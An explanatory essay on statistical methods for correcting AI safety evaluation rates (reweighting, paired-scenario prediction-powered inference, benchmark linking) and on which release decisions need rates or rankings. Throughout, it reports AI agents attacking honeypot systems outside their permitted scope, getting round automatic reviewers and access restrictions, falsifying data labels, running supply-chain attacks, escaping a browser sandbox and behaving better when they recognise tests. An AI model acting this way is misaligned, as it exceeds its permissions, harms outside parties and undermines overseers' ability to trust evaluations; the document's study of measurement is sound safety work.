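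Generated suites will often fail the other requirements too. If a model recognises generated scenarios as tests more often than human-written ones, it matters which suite the model takes. A report by the National Academies reserves the word "equating" for versions that are built to the same blueprint, have about the same difficulty and reliability, and are given under the same conditions for the same purpose. Few generated suites are that close to their reference. The items within a suite can measure different things, though. Dorans and colleagues (2014), in *The Invariance of Latent and Observed Linking Functions*, require only that the two total scores measure the same thing, even if it's complex. A suite that mixes flattery with deception could qualify if the reference mixes them in the same way.

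The last requirement is probably the most useful check for AI evaluations. *Population Invariance and the Equatability of Tests* (Dorans and Holland, 2000) explains that when two tests can't be equated, the right conversion may differ between populations, and it proposes two measures of the difference. A tester could similarly fit separate lines for older and newer models, or for each developer's models, and compare the converted rates, though this would take many more than five anchors. If the lines give different rates, no single line is safe to use on a new model.

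### Changing the mix of scenarios

Some generated suites may have inflated rates only because they contain too many severe scenarios. Reweighting keeps the scenarios but changes how much each type counts toward the rate.

1. Sort the scenarios into types, such as mild and severe pressure.
2. Decide what share *w* each type should have, for instance by counting the types in a human-written sample.
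3. Measure the model's rate *p* on each type in the generated suite.
4. Multiply each rate by its share and add up the results: corrected rate = Σ*wp*.

The invented model lies in 2% of rollouts under mild pressure and 50% under severe pressure, so it lies in 26% of rollouts on a generated suite with equal numbers of both. If 95% of human-written scenarios are mild, the corrected rate is 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 50% = 4.4%. This correction uses the human-written scenarios only to estimate the shares of mild and severe pressure, so it doesn't require running the model on them. Estimating the shares from 100 scenarios adds an error of about 1 percentage point in this example.

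The method assumes that mild generated scenarios provoke lying as often as mild human-written ones. If the generated ones are slightly more provocative, with a lying rate of 6% instead of 2%, the corrected rate is 8.2%, nearly twice the true rate. Such differences can be hard to see, as Recht and colleagues found with their rebuilt image sets.

Reweighting also can't add a type of scenario the generator never wrote, and it gives imprecise rates when a type has few examples. With 5 mild scenarios and 95 severe ones, the corrected lying rate would have a standard error of about 6 points, because it would depend almost entirely on the 5 mild scenarios.

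It also cannot remove errors unrelated to the mix, such as those the simulated environment caused in the forecasts by Williams and colleagues.

### Correcting with paired scenarios

Another approach measures the generated suite's error directly, one scenario at a time. *AutoEval Done Right* (Boyeau, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2024) uses prediction-powered inference, a technique from 2023. It needs a few items that both people and a language model have labelled, and many that only the model has labelled. Comparing the two sets of labels on the first group gives an estimate of the model's bias, which is then subtracted from the model's average over the rest.

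Methods that combine cheap and expensive labels apply both to the same items. A generated scenario differs from a human-written one, so each generated scenario needs a human-written partner. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, a 2025 paper, describes a close parallel in robotics. Researchers run a robot in a few real settings and in simulated copies of them, then in many more simulated settings.

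Suppose people write one-line outlines of 1,100 situations. A tester picks 100 at random for people to turn into full scenarios, and a language model writes its own scenario from each of the 1,100 outlines. The model under test then runs once on each scenario. These are the results for the 100 outlines that have both a human-written and a generated scenario.

| | Variant shows the behaviour | Variant doesn't | Total |
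|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written scenario shows it | 7 | 1 | 8 |
| Human-written scenario doesn't | 12 | 80 | 92 |
| Total | 19 | 81 | 100 |

The rate is 8% on the human-written scenarios and 19% on their variants, which is 11 points too high. The rate on the other 1,000 variants is 20%, and the plain correction subtracts 11 points from it to get 9%.

That estimate has no systematic error, however biased the variants are, but it is less precise than the estimate from the 100 human-written scenarios alone, despite using a thousand extra rollouts. Its standard error is 3.7 points, while the human-written scenarios give 8% with a standard error of 2.7 points.

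### How much weight to give the variants

The solution is to rely on the variants only partly. Let *h* be 1 if a human-written scenario shows the behaviour and 0 if not, and let *g* be the same for its variant. With *n* pairs and *N* further variants, the weighted estimate is

estimate = *h̄* + λ(*G* − *ḡ*)

where *h̄* and *ḡ* are the rates in the pairs, *G* is the rate on the further variants, and λ is the weight. A weight of 1 gives the plain correction, and a weight of 0 ignores the variants, as *Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024) also explains. The variance of the estimate is

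[Var(*h*) − 2λCov(*h*,*g*) + λ²(1 + *n*/*N*)Var(*g*)] / *n*

The middle term is the benefit of the variants, and the last is the noise they add. Setting the derivative with respect to λ to zero gives the best weight:

λ = Cov(*h*,*g*) / [(1 + *n*/*N*)Var(*g*)]

In the example, both scenarios show the behaviour in 7% of pairs, so the covariance is 0.07 − 0.08 × 0.19 = 0.0548. The variance of *g* is 0.19 × 0.81 = 0.1539, and *n*/*N* is 0.1. The best weight is therefore 0.0548/(1.1 × 0.1539) = 0.32, and the estimate is 8% + 0.32 × 1% = 8.3%.

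| Method | Weight | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 further variants, uncorrected | – | 20.0% | 1.3 points |
| Human-written scenarios alone | 0 | 8.0% | 2.7 points |
| Plain correction | 1 | 9.0% | 3.7 points |
| Weighted correction | 0.32 | 8.3% | 2.4 points |

According to the variance formula, an estimate that uses the variants has lower variance than one from the human-written scenarios alone if the weight is above 0 and below twice the best weight. The plain correction has a weight of 1, so it helps only if the best weight is above 0.5. It can't help with rates of 8% and 19%, because the best weight would be only 0.38 even if all eight human-written scenarios that showed the behaviour had variants that showed it too.

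At the best weight, the variance is

Var(*h*)/*n* × [1 − ρ²/(1 + *n*/*N*)]

where ρ is the correlation between *h* and *g* across the pairs. Here ρ is 0.51, which cuts the variance by 24%. The result is as precise as 132 human-written scenarios would be without variants. This is a useful saving, but the 95% interval still runs from about 4% to 13%.

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, call this choice of weight "power tuning" and prove that with large samples it never does worse than human data alone. The idea is older in statistics, where it is called control variates. *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback* (2025) applies it to judges that compare two models' answers, and finds that the share of human labels saved is ρ². The paper also suggests training the judge on existing human labels to raise ρ. A tester could similarly improve a generator's instructions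 until its variants track their originals more closely, using pairs that are not in the final estimate.

The gains in practice look similar to those in the example. Boyeau and colleagues found that the weighted method was as effective as having about 50% more human labels when they estimated the accuracy of image classifiers, and 20% to 25% more when they ranked language models by people's preferences. In a test of models that predict the effects of protein mutations, the plain correction did worse than human data alone, while the weighted method was again as effective as having about 50% more labels.

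### What the pairs have to provide

The weighted correction works only if the two scenarios in a pair tend to give the same result. Two suites written separately have no pairs, so a tester can't calculate the covariance. Bloom's scenarios, for example, usually have no human-written partners. Matching scenarios at random would give a covariance of about zero, and the method would then give the generated suite almost no weight.

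The further variants also have to cover the same population of situations as the pairs. Boyeau and colleagues warn that their guarantees fail if the two sets come from different populations, although they offer adjusted versions for some such differences. Writing ten more variants of each of the same 100 situations would show more precisely how the model behaves on variants of those situations, but not whether the 100 situations were unusually easy or hard.

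Scenarios that share a template don't count as independent pairs. *Cluster-Robust Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) extends prediction-powered inference to clustered items.

A small sample makes the weight uncertain, because the same few pairs are used to estimate both the weight and the correction. *No Free Lunch* (2025) shows that the weighted method can then do worse than human data alone, unless the correlation is high enough for the number of pairs. If the data are normally distributed and there are unlimited further variants, ρ² has to exceed 1/(*n* − 2), so ρ has to be above about 0.10 with 100 pairs and 0.35 with 10. Results for a rare behaviour are far from normally distributed, so these thresholds are only a rough guide.

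The method barely helps with very rare behaviours. If none of the 100 human-written scenarios shows the behaviour, the covariance is zero, so the weight is zero and the estimate stays at 0%. A larger sample doesn't solve this, because a suite that makes a rare behaviour common can't correlate strongly with one where it stays rare. If the behaviour has a rate of 0.1% on human-written scenarios and 20% on their variants, the highest possible ρ is 0.06, and the variants can reduce the number of human-written scenarios needed by at most 0.4%. The suite is therefore nearly useless for this correction because of the same provocation that makes it good at ranking models. Replacing the variant's yes-or-no result with the judge's full score might help, since a finer score could show which situations came close to producing the behaviour.

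Some newer methods decide how much to trust the automatically produced data as results come in. *Adaptive Prediction-Powered AutoEval with Reliability and Efficiency Guarantees* (2025) tests whether a model meets a required standard, such as a maximum error rate, and falls back on real data if the automatic evaluator is inaccurate. That would suit a safety threshold, but few, if any, published studies seem to have used these corrections on generated safety scenarios, so it is mostly unknown how strongly variants correlate with their originals. The correlation depends partly on how much the model's chance of misbehaving varies between situations. If that chance were the same in all of them, the pairs wouldn't correlate at all.

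### When a new model is unlike the anchors

Linking is most likely to fail when a new model behaves in a new way, which is also when safety testers most need a reliable correction. Suppose a new model, F, has a rate of 24% on suite X. The link converts this to 4%, as it does for model A. But F may recognise suite X's scenarios as tests and behave better on them, which could cancel out the effect of the extra provocation. F's rate on the human-written suite would then also be 24%, six times the corrected figure. The five anchors would still fit their line perfectly, so checking the link by leaving one of them out wouldn't reveal the problem.

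Research on benchmark prediction has measured how large the errors can be in a related task. These methods estimate a model's score on a full benchmark from its results on a few of the questions, using older models' results on all of them. This is easier than linking a generated suite to a human-written one, because the questions all come from the same benchmark.

Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, compared 11 benchmark prediction methods on 19 benchmarks, with at least 84 models on each. They tested each new model on only 50 questions. When the new models resembled the old ones, a regression on the older models' results cut the average error by 37% compared with averaging the 50 answers. When the new models were stronger than all the old ones, most methods did no better than averaging.

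Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, found the same weakness in their own method, which chooses the most informative questions and fits a regression to older models' scores. They normally test it on models similar to those used to fit it. In a harder test, they fitted it to 30 models from the weaker half and predicted the scores of the top 30% of models, using a tenth of each benchmark's questions. This table shows root mean squared errors in points.

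| Method | Error, similar models | Error, stronger models | Kendall's tau, similar models | Kendall's tau, stronger models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowyer and colleagues' regression | 1.9 | 11.4 | 0.84 | 0.51 |
| Average of a random sample | 3.5 | 3.8 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| AIPW | 3.0 | 3.6 | 0.77 | 0.77 |

The method that was most accurate for similar models was three times worse than a plain random sample for stronger models, and it also made the ranking less accurate. Models from a new developer were much less of a problem than models with a new level of ability. When Bowyer and colleagues held out a whole model family, such as Qwen or Llama, their regression's error hardly changed.

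Augmented inverse propensity weighting (AIPW) is closely related to prediction-powered inference. It kept working because it checks its predictions against the new model's own answers, while a link takes its correction from other models. Poor predictions limit AIPW's gains but don't make its estimates badly wrong. For the stronger models, its advantage over the random sample shrank from about 15% to 6%. The paired correction is protected in the same way, as long as the tester runs every new model on the human-written scenarios again.

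A new model could differ from its predecessors in behaviour as well as ability, because it detects tests more often or because its developer trained it on scenarios like those in the tests. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) estimates how far to trust a predicted benchmark score, using features of the benchmark and the model and how much different predictors disagree. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) presents a method that doesn't need models to have answered the same questions, but it still relies on responses from earlier models.

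Fitting a link to older models and testing it on those released later is a better check than leaving out one anchor at a time. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026) uses this design for capability benchmarks and includes a correction for new models that differ from old ones as a group. The correction requires the new models' average, which a tester doesn't have before running them on the reference.

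Even a tester who uses a link should therefore run each new model on some human-written scenarios and compare the result with the prediction. If the link predicts a rate of 4%, 100 scenarios would be enough to reveal a model like F, which would produce about 24 cases instead of 4. A smaller change could easily go unnoticed, because the tester would need to see at least 8 cases before chance became an unlikely explanation. A model whose true rate had doubled to 8% would produce fewer than 8 cases almost half the time.

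## Which safety decisions need the order of models and which need the rate?

Correcting a generated suite's rates takes human-written scenarios and extra rollouts for each new model, so it's worth checking first whether a decision needs accurate rates. Some decisions need only the right order of models. Others depend on the size of a difference in rates, the level of a rate, or whether a behaviour happens even once.

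### Choosing among checkpoints

Developers save versions of a model during training, called checkpoints, and choose one to release. If safety were the only consideration, they would just need to find the checkpoint with the lowest rate, and errors in the order of the others would not matter. The loss from a wrong choice is the difference between the chosen checkpoint's true rate and the lowest true rate available.

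Suppose that the five invented models are checkpoints and that their rates on the human-written suite are the true ones. A team using suite X correctly chooses A, while a team using suite Y chooses D, which is 3 points worse. A random choice would be 8.4 points worse than A on average, mainly because it might be E. So although suite Y has a rho of zero, using it still keeps the team from choosing E, the one very bad option.

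Teams also care about how useful a checkpoint is. Suppose D is more useful than A, and the team would accept up to 5 points more misbehaviour in return. The true gap is 3 points, so the team should choose D, but the gap on suite X is 12 points, which would lead the team to choose A. Even a perfect ranking can't settle this trade-off, because the team needs to know the size of the gap.

### Checking a new model against its predecessor

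With only two models, the order shows whether the new one is worse. But a rule against any increase would block many models because of noise, so a team would normally allow a small margin. The right margin depends on the suite. With a margin of 2 points, B should be an acceptable replacement for A, because the true rate rises by only 1 point. But B fails on suite X, because the rate measured there rises by 4 points.

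Repeated comparisons can also hide a gradual increase in the rate. If a developer releases A, B, C and D in turn and allows each model's rate to be 1 point higher than its predecessor's, every model can pass while the rate rises from 4% to 7%. Comparing each new model with a fixed early one, as well as with its predecessor, would reveal this.

OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi takes the similar scores as a sign that alignment is falling behind, because he expects tests to become more misleading over time and the challenges to get harder.

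A comparison also needs enough cases. In OpenAI's replay of internal coding tasks, serious flags fell by about half, from 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol to 34 for GPT-6 Astra. If the flags are independent, the 95% interval for the reduction runs from about 30% to 69%. This is good evidence that Astra did better on these tasks, but the size of the improvement is much less certain. Both models also need to be run on the same version of the test. OpenAI warns readers not to compare scores across system cards, because its policies, graders and datasets change.

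### Measuring whether a mitigation helped

A mitigation is a change meant to make a behaviour rarer or less harmful. Mitigations usually have drawbacks, so a developer needs to know how much each one helps. For instance, Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI's new monitoring for Astra adds about 20% computing overhead.

A generated suite can get the direction of an effect right and its size wrong. Suppose a mitigation lowers a model's log-odds by 1 on both suites:

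| Model | Human-written suite, before | After | Suite X, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4% | 1.5% | 24% | 10% |
| E | 40% | 20% | 83% | 64% |

A's rate drops by 2.5 points on the human-written suite and 14 points on suite X, although the relative reduction is around 60% on both. E's rate drops by nearly the same number of points on both suites, but the relative reduction is 51% on one and 23% on the other. Neither measure is reliably similar across suites, so a developer should publish the rates before and after, not just the improvement.

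The effect can also differ between models. OpenAI tested a confirmation policy, which is instructions on when a model has to get the user's approval, for example before buying something. In realistic workplace tests, the policy cut the share of runs with misaligned outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0% for Sol, but only from 3.4% to 3.0% for Astra. A team that had measured the policy only on Sol would have expected it to prevent more than half of Astra's misaligned outcomes, but it prevented about an eighth.

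### Passing a release threshold

Whether a model passes a fixed limit depends on its rate. Suppose a developer will release only models with a true rate below 10%. This table shows the decisions on the two generated suites at that limit, and on suite Y at a limit of 5.5%.

| Model | True rate | Suite X, limit 10% | Suite Y, limit 10% | Suite Y, limit 5.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4% | Wrongly fails | Rightly passes | Wrongly fails |
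| B | 5% | Wrongly fails | Rightly passes | Wrongly fails |
| C | 6% | Wrongly fails | Rightly passes | Wrongly passes |
| D | 7% | Wrongly fails | Rightly passes | Wrongly passes |
| E | 40% | Rightly fails | Rightly fails | Rightly fails |

Suite Y's rates lead to the right decision for all five models when the limit is 10%, but to the wrong decision for four of them when the limit is 5.5%. The rates are off by up to 3 points, which is harmless only when the true rates are more than 3 points from the limit.

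With a limit of 45%, Suite X would get all five decisions right, because it raises rates by 2 in log-odds and so reports a true rate of 10% as about 45%. But the team could only find that limit by correcting the suite's rates with anchor models.

A team that used only suite Y to choose and check a model would release D. D meets the limit, but A would have been better. A team with both suites could choose A on suite X and then use suite Y to confirm that A's rate, 7%, is below the 10% limit.

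Choosing the safest model can't replace checking its rate against the limit. If suite X's rates were the true ones, A would still be the safest of the five models, but it would misbehave in 24% of rollouts, more than twice the limit, and the developer shouldn't release any of them. The order is the same in both cases, so the developer couldn't use it to tell an acceptable set of models from an unacceptable one.

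Sampling noise makes a limit harder to apply. With 100 rollouts, the 95% Wilson interval falls entirely below 10% only if the model misbehaves at most 4 times. D, with a true rate of 7%, would meet that condition only about one time in six. A developer who requires the whole interval to fall below the limit would therefore reject many acceptable models when the suite is small.

How cautious to be depends on the costs of the two possible mistakes. If releasing a model above the limit is *k* times as costly as holding back a model below it, the developer should release only if the probability that the model is above the limit is less than

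1/(1 + *k*)

If releasing a bad model does 19 times as much harm as withholding a good one, the probability that the model is bad has to be below 5% to justify release. If it does 999 times as much harm, the probability has to be below 0.1%, and a suite of 100 scenarios will rarely provide that much confidence.

### Estimating expected harm

The usual estimate of expected harm is

expected harm = rate × exposure × severity

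Exposure is the number of occasions on which the behaviour could occur, and severity is the average harm each time it does. If a model gives a harmful reply in 2 out of 100,000 conversations and has 10 million conversations a day, it gives 200 harmful replies a day. Using an elicitation rate of 40% instead would give a meaningless 4 million, so the formula needs a rate from real use, or a good forecast of one.

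An error in the rate changes the estimate of expected harm by the same factor, so a rate that is double the true value doubles the estimate. But the other two factors in the estimate are often very uncertain too. If estimates of severity differ by a factor of ten, reducing the rate's error from a factor of 2 to 1.5 would probably not change the decision.

A model with a lower rate can still do more harm in total. Astra had 34 serious flags and Sol had 73, so Astra would produce more flags than Sol did if people gave it more than about 2.1 times as many tasks. Total harm can also be higher if each incident is more severe. *Section 4a*, a summary of part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that Anthropic considered the model its best-aligned so far and also the one with the greatest alignment-related risk. Misbehaviour was rarer, but a more capable model could do more damage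 when it happened.

For deliberate attacks, exposure includes repeated attempts. An attack with a 1% chance of success has a 14% chance of succeeding at least once in 15 independent attempts. For prompt injection, OpenAI reports the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed, which was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for Sol in tests by the security company Gray Swan.

### Ruling out a rare disaster

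If a model does something catastrophic in a realistic test, the developer learns that it can happen, whatever the rate. The developer learns much less from finding no cases.

Tests that provoke a behaviour can make a result of zero more informative. Suppose a behaviour is 1,000 times as common in a suite as in real use. If it never appears in 1,000 rollouts, its rate in the suite is probably below 0.3%, so its rate in real use is probably below 3 in a million. But nobody can know this factor for a behaviour they have never seen in real use, and it may be different for the new model.

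OpenAI ran a test of this kind after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. In very difficult hacking exercises, the researchers planted a second copy of the answer on a nearby system that the model had no permission to attack. At the highest reasoning setting, Sol made a substantial attack on this "honeypot" in 55.4% of runs, while Astra never did. OpenAI adds that this result doesn't show Astra would respect every real-world boundary, since the test covers only two planted systems in one unusual kind of task.

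A false alarm requires an investigation, while a missed disaster could do harm that far outweighs the expense of the whole testing programme. OpenAI's monitor has a top severity level for actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan, and so far only false alarms and tests of the monitor have triggered it. Someone therefore has to read the transcript before treating a single case as proof.

### Is the order enough?

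The best argument for relying on order is that a suite's rates depend on somewhat arbitrary choices about its scenarios. For example, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, put models in simulated hacking exercises where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident, and checked whether they attacked outside targets. In an early result in OpenAI's system card, Astra did so in 60 of 499 runs. When AISI ruled out internet access more explicitly, the number fell to 2 of 500.

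One edit to the instructions made a thirtyfold difference. Neither 12% nor 0.4% is the model's true rate of attacking outsiders, because the rate depends on what people tell it. One might conclude that testers should stop measuring rates and only compare models under identical conditions, where many errors cancel.

The order of the models can also depend on the scenarios. This table compares Sol and Astra on several tests of conduct. All rows but the last come from OpenAI's system card, and the results on falsified labels come from tests by Apollo Research, an outside evaluator.

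| Behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Trying to get round a refusal by an automatic reviewer | 5% | 0% |
| Trying to get round a warning or access restriction | 64% | 19% |
| Following improper instructions on a message board | 52% | 0% |
| Attacking the honeypot | 55.4% | 0% |
| Falsifying data labels | 36% | 0.17% |
| Completing a simulated supply-chain attack (AISI) | 6.3% | 29.2% |

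Astra looks safer than Sol in every row except the last, which covers supply-chain attacks, where an attacker plants malicious code in software that others rely on. That row's figures come from AISI's published results, as given in Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). An older model, GPT-5.5, never completed such an attack, though, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*, it took a smaller set of tests.

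The disagreement with the honeypot test is the most troubling, because both tests ask whether a model stuck on a difficult hacking exercise will attack something outside its permitted scope. Sol is far worse on one test and Astra on the other. The set-ups differ a lot. OpenAI planted its honeypot in an existing academic benchmark, while AISI used Petri. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) explains that language models simulated the whole scenario.

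Astra's belief that it was in a simulation could explain the reversal. Astra often considered whether its surroundings were simulated, and AISI regards this as the main limitation of its results. If Astra attacked only because it believed that nobody could get hurt, the last row doesn't show how it would treat real targets. But a model could also mistake a real environment for a simulation. OpenAI's system card mentions earlier incidents in which other companies' models described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting outside their scope.

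The order of models carries over from one test to another only if the situations are similar enough, as the conflicting rankings that Li and colleagues found also suggest. Order is still useful, since it held in many of the studies of closely matched tests. But its dependence on similarity weakens the claim that order can safely be applied to other situations when rates can't.

### Is a rate needed, or just one failure?

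People who insist on rates can reply that harm depends on how many people a model affects, not on how it compares with other models. If a model gives 200 people dangerous advice every day, those people are still at risk even if its predecessor gave such advice to 400. Only the rate can show whether a risk is acceptable. In the example where A is the safest model at 24%, a ranking would show that A is the safest but leave out the 24%.

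This argument is right that the decision needs a rate, but that doesn't mean a generated suite can measure it. A developer who applied a 10% limit to suite X would reject four acceptable models, and one who used a suite that was too mild could release a dangerous one. The defender of order is therefore right to distrust a rate taken directly from a provocative suite. It is more sensible to get the rate from another source, such as replayed conversations or monitoring after release. Comparing models may be easier, but it wouldn't show whether any of them is within the limit.

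Others argue that a stress test needs neither the order of models nor the rate of failures, because its purpose is to find failures that people can fix. An incident during AISI's own cyber testing supports this. AISI found 19 unauthorised actions by agents in 10 of 122 runs. It terminated all the runs within an hour of the alert, stopped related evaluations and disabled internal access to the most capable models. It did not need to estimate a rate first, because an agent had acted outside the limits of the test whether the true rate was 2% or 20%.

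Gupta and colleagues recommend Petri for finding cases of a behaviour and Bloom for measuring how common it is. OpenAI likewise keeps its traditional tests for situations that are very unlikely in real use, and uses replayed conversations to estimate how often behaviours occur.

One confirmed failure is enough to justify an investigation, but often not enough to decide whether to release a model. Most models will probably fail somehow under enough pressure. Both Astra and Sol completed supply-chain attacks in AISI's tests, so a rule against any failure would have rejected both and couldn't have helped anyone choose between them. Developers also have limited time, so they need to know roughly how often each failure occurs to decide which to fix first.

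Whether a single failure justifies delaying a model depends on its severity. One case of flattery in 10,000 conversations wouldn't, but one realistic case of an agent copying itself to an outside server might, because agents' actions can be irreversible, as Li and colleagues point out. A developer can filter out a harmful sentence before anyone reads it, but can't always recover a deleted file or cancel a payment.

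### What developers use now

The main thresholds in developers' safety frameworks are for capabilities, not for rates of misbehaviour. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, has "High" and "Critical" capability levels in areas such as cybersecurity. A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if, given the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

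OpenAI decided that Astra had reached this level after it completed particular attacks in testing. OpenAI's announcement, *Path to Astra*, describes one in which the model broke out of a web browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the computer itself. A successful attack of this kind is strong evidence of the capability even if the model fails on most attempts, so whether the model ever succeeds matters much more here than its success rate.

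Crossing the threshold meant Astra required stronger safeguards, but it didn't prevent the model's release. Constantin reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework, so the rules may change.

For conduct, OpenAI mostly argues by comparison. In the system card, it calls Astra "better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol" and supports this with differences between the two models' rates. It also describes "blocking" alignment evaluations, which a model must pass before broad internal use, so OpenAI must have some standard for passing, though this needn't be a maximum rate. The more recent GPT-6.2 card also argues by comparison, with GPT-6 Astra as the baseline. One comparison showed that the new models resisted jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety training) less well, which led OpenAI to adjust when they refuse high-risk requests.

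OpenAI says its difficult prompts currently inform both system cards and launch decisions. Scores on these prompts can support a claim that one model is better than another, but not a claim that either model's failure rate in public use is acceptably low.

Anthropic's recent system cards also rely on comparisons. Anthropic described Claude Opus 4.6's overall rate of misaligned behaviour as "comparably low" to that of its predecessor, Opus 4.5. It judged Claude Sonnet 5 better than Sonnet 4.6 on most alignment measures, but not as well aligned as Anthropic's more capable recent models. Comparing a model with several others, rather than only its predecessor, makes a gradual decline easier to notice.

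Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in February 2026, puts more weight on an overall judgement of risk than on whether a model crosses a single threshold. Anthropic publishes these judgements in regular Risk Reports. For Mythos Preview, it judged the overall risk from misalignment to be very low but higher than for earlier models. That judgement gives a level of risk as well as a comparison between models. But it also covers severity and safeguards, and nobody could derive it from an elicitation rate.

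AISI doesn't decide whether companies release their models. It gives rates for Astra, Sol and GPT-5.5, but its main conclusions are that Astra attacked more often than the earlier models and might attempt such attacks outside a simulation. The comparison between models supports the first conclusion, and the second is only about whether such attacks might happen, so neither depends on 29.2% being an accurate forecast.

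AISI switched off the classifiers designed to block such attacks, so its result can't be the rate for a protected product. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes several layers of protection, including sandboxes, alignment tests and monitoring. If the safeguards stopped 99% of attempts, a rate of 29.2% without them would fall to about 0.3%. A maximum acceptable rate set for the model alone could therefore be too strict for a well-protected product and too lenient for an unprotected one.

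Still, how reassuring a comparison is depends on the model used as the baseline. OpenAI built the honeypot test because earlier models had attacked a real company, so doing better than Sol on it is a fairly modest standard. An absolute limit on forecast rates would be more demanding, and it may now be feasible for common behaviours. But OpenAI admits that occasional very large errors make its forecasts less trustworthy for deployment decisions, because a predicted jump in a behaviour could be real or a fault in the simulation.
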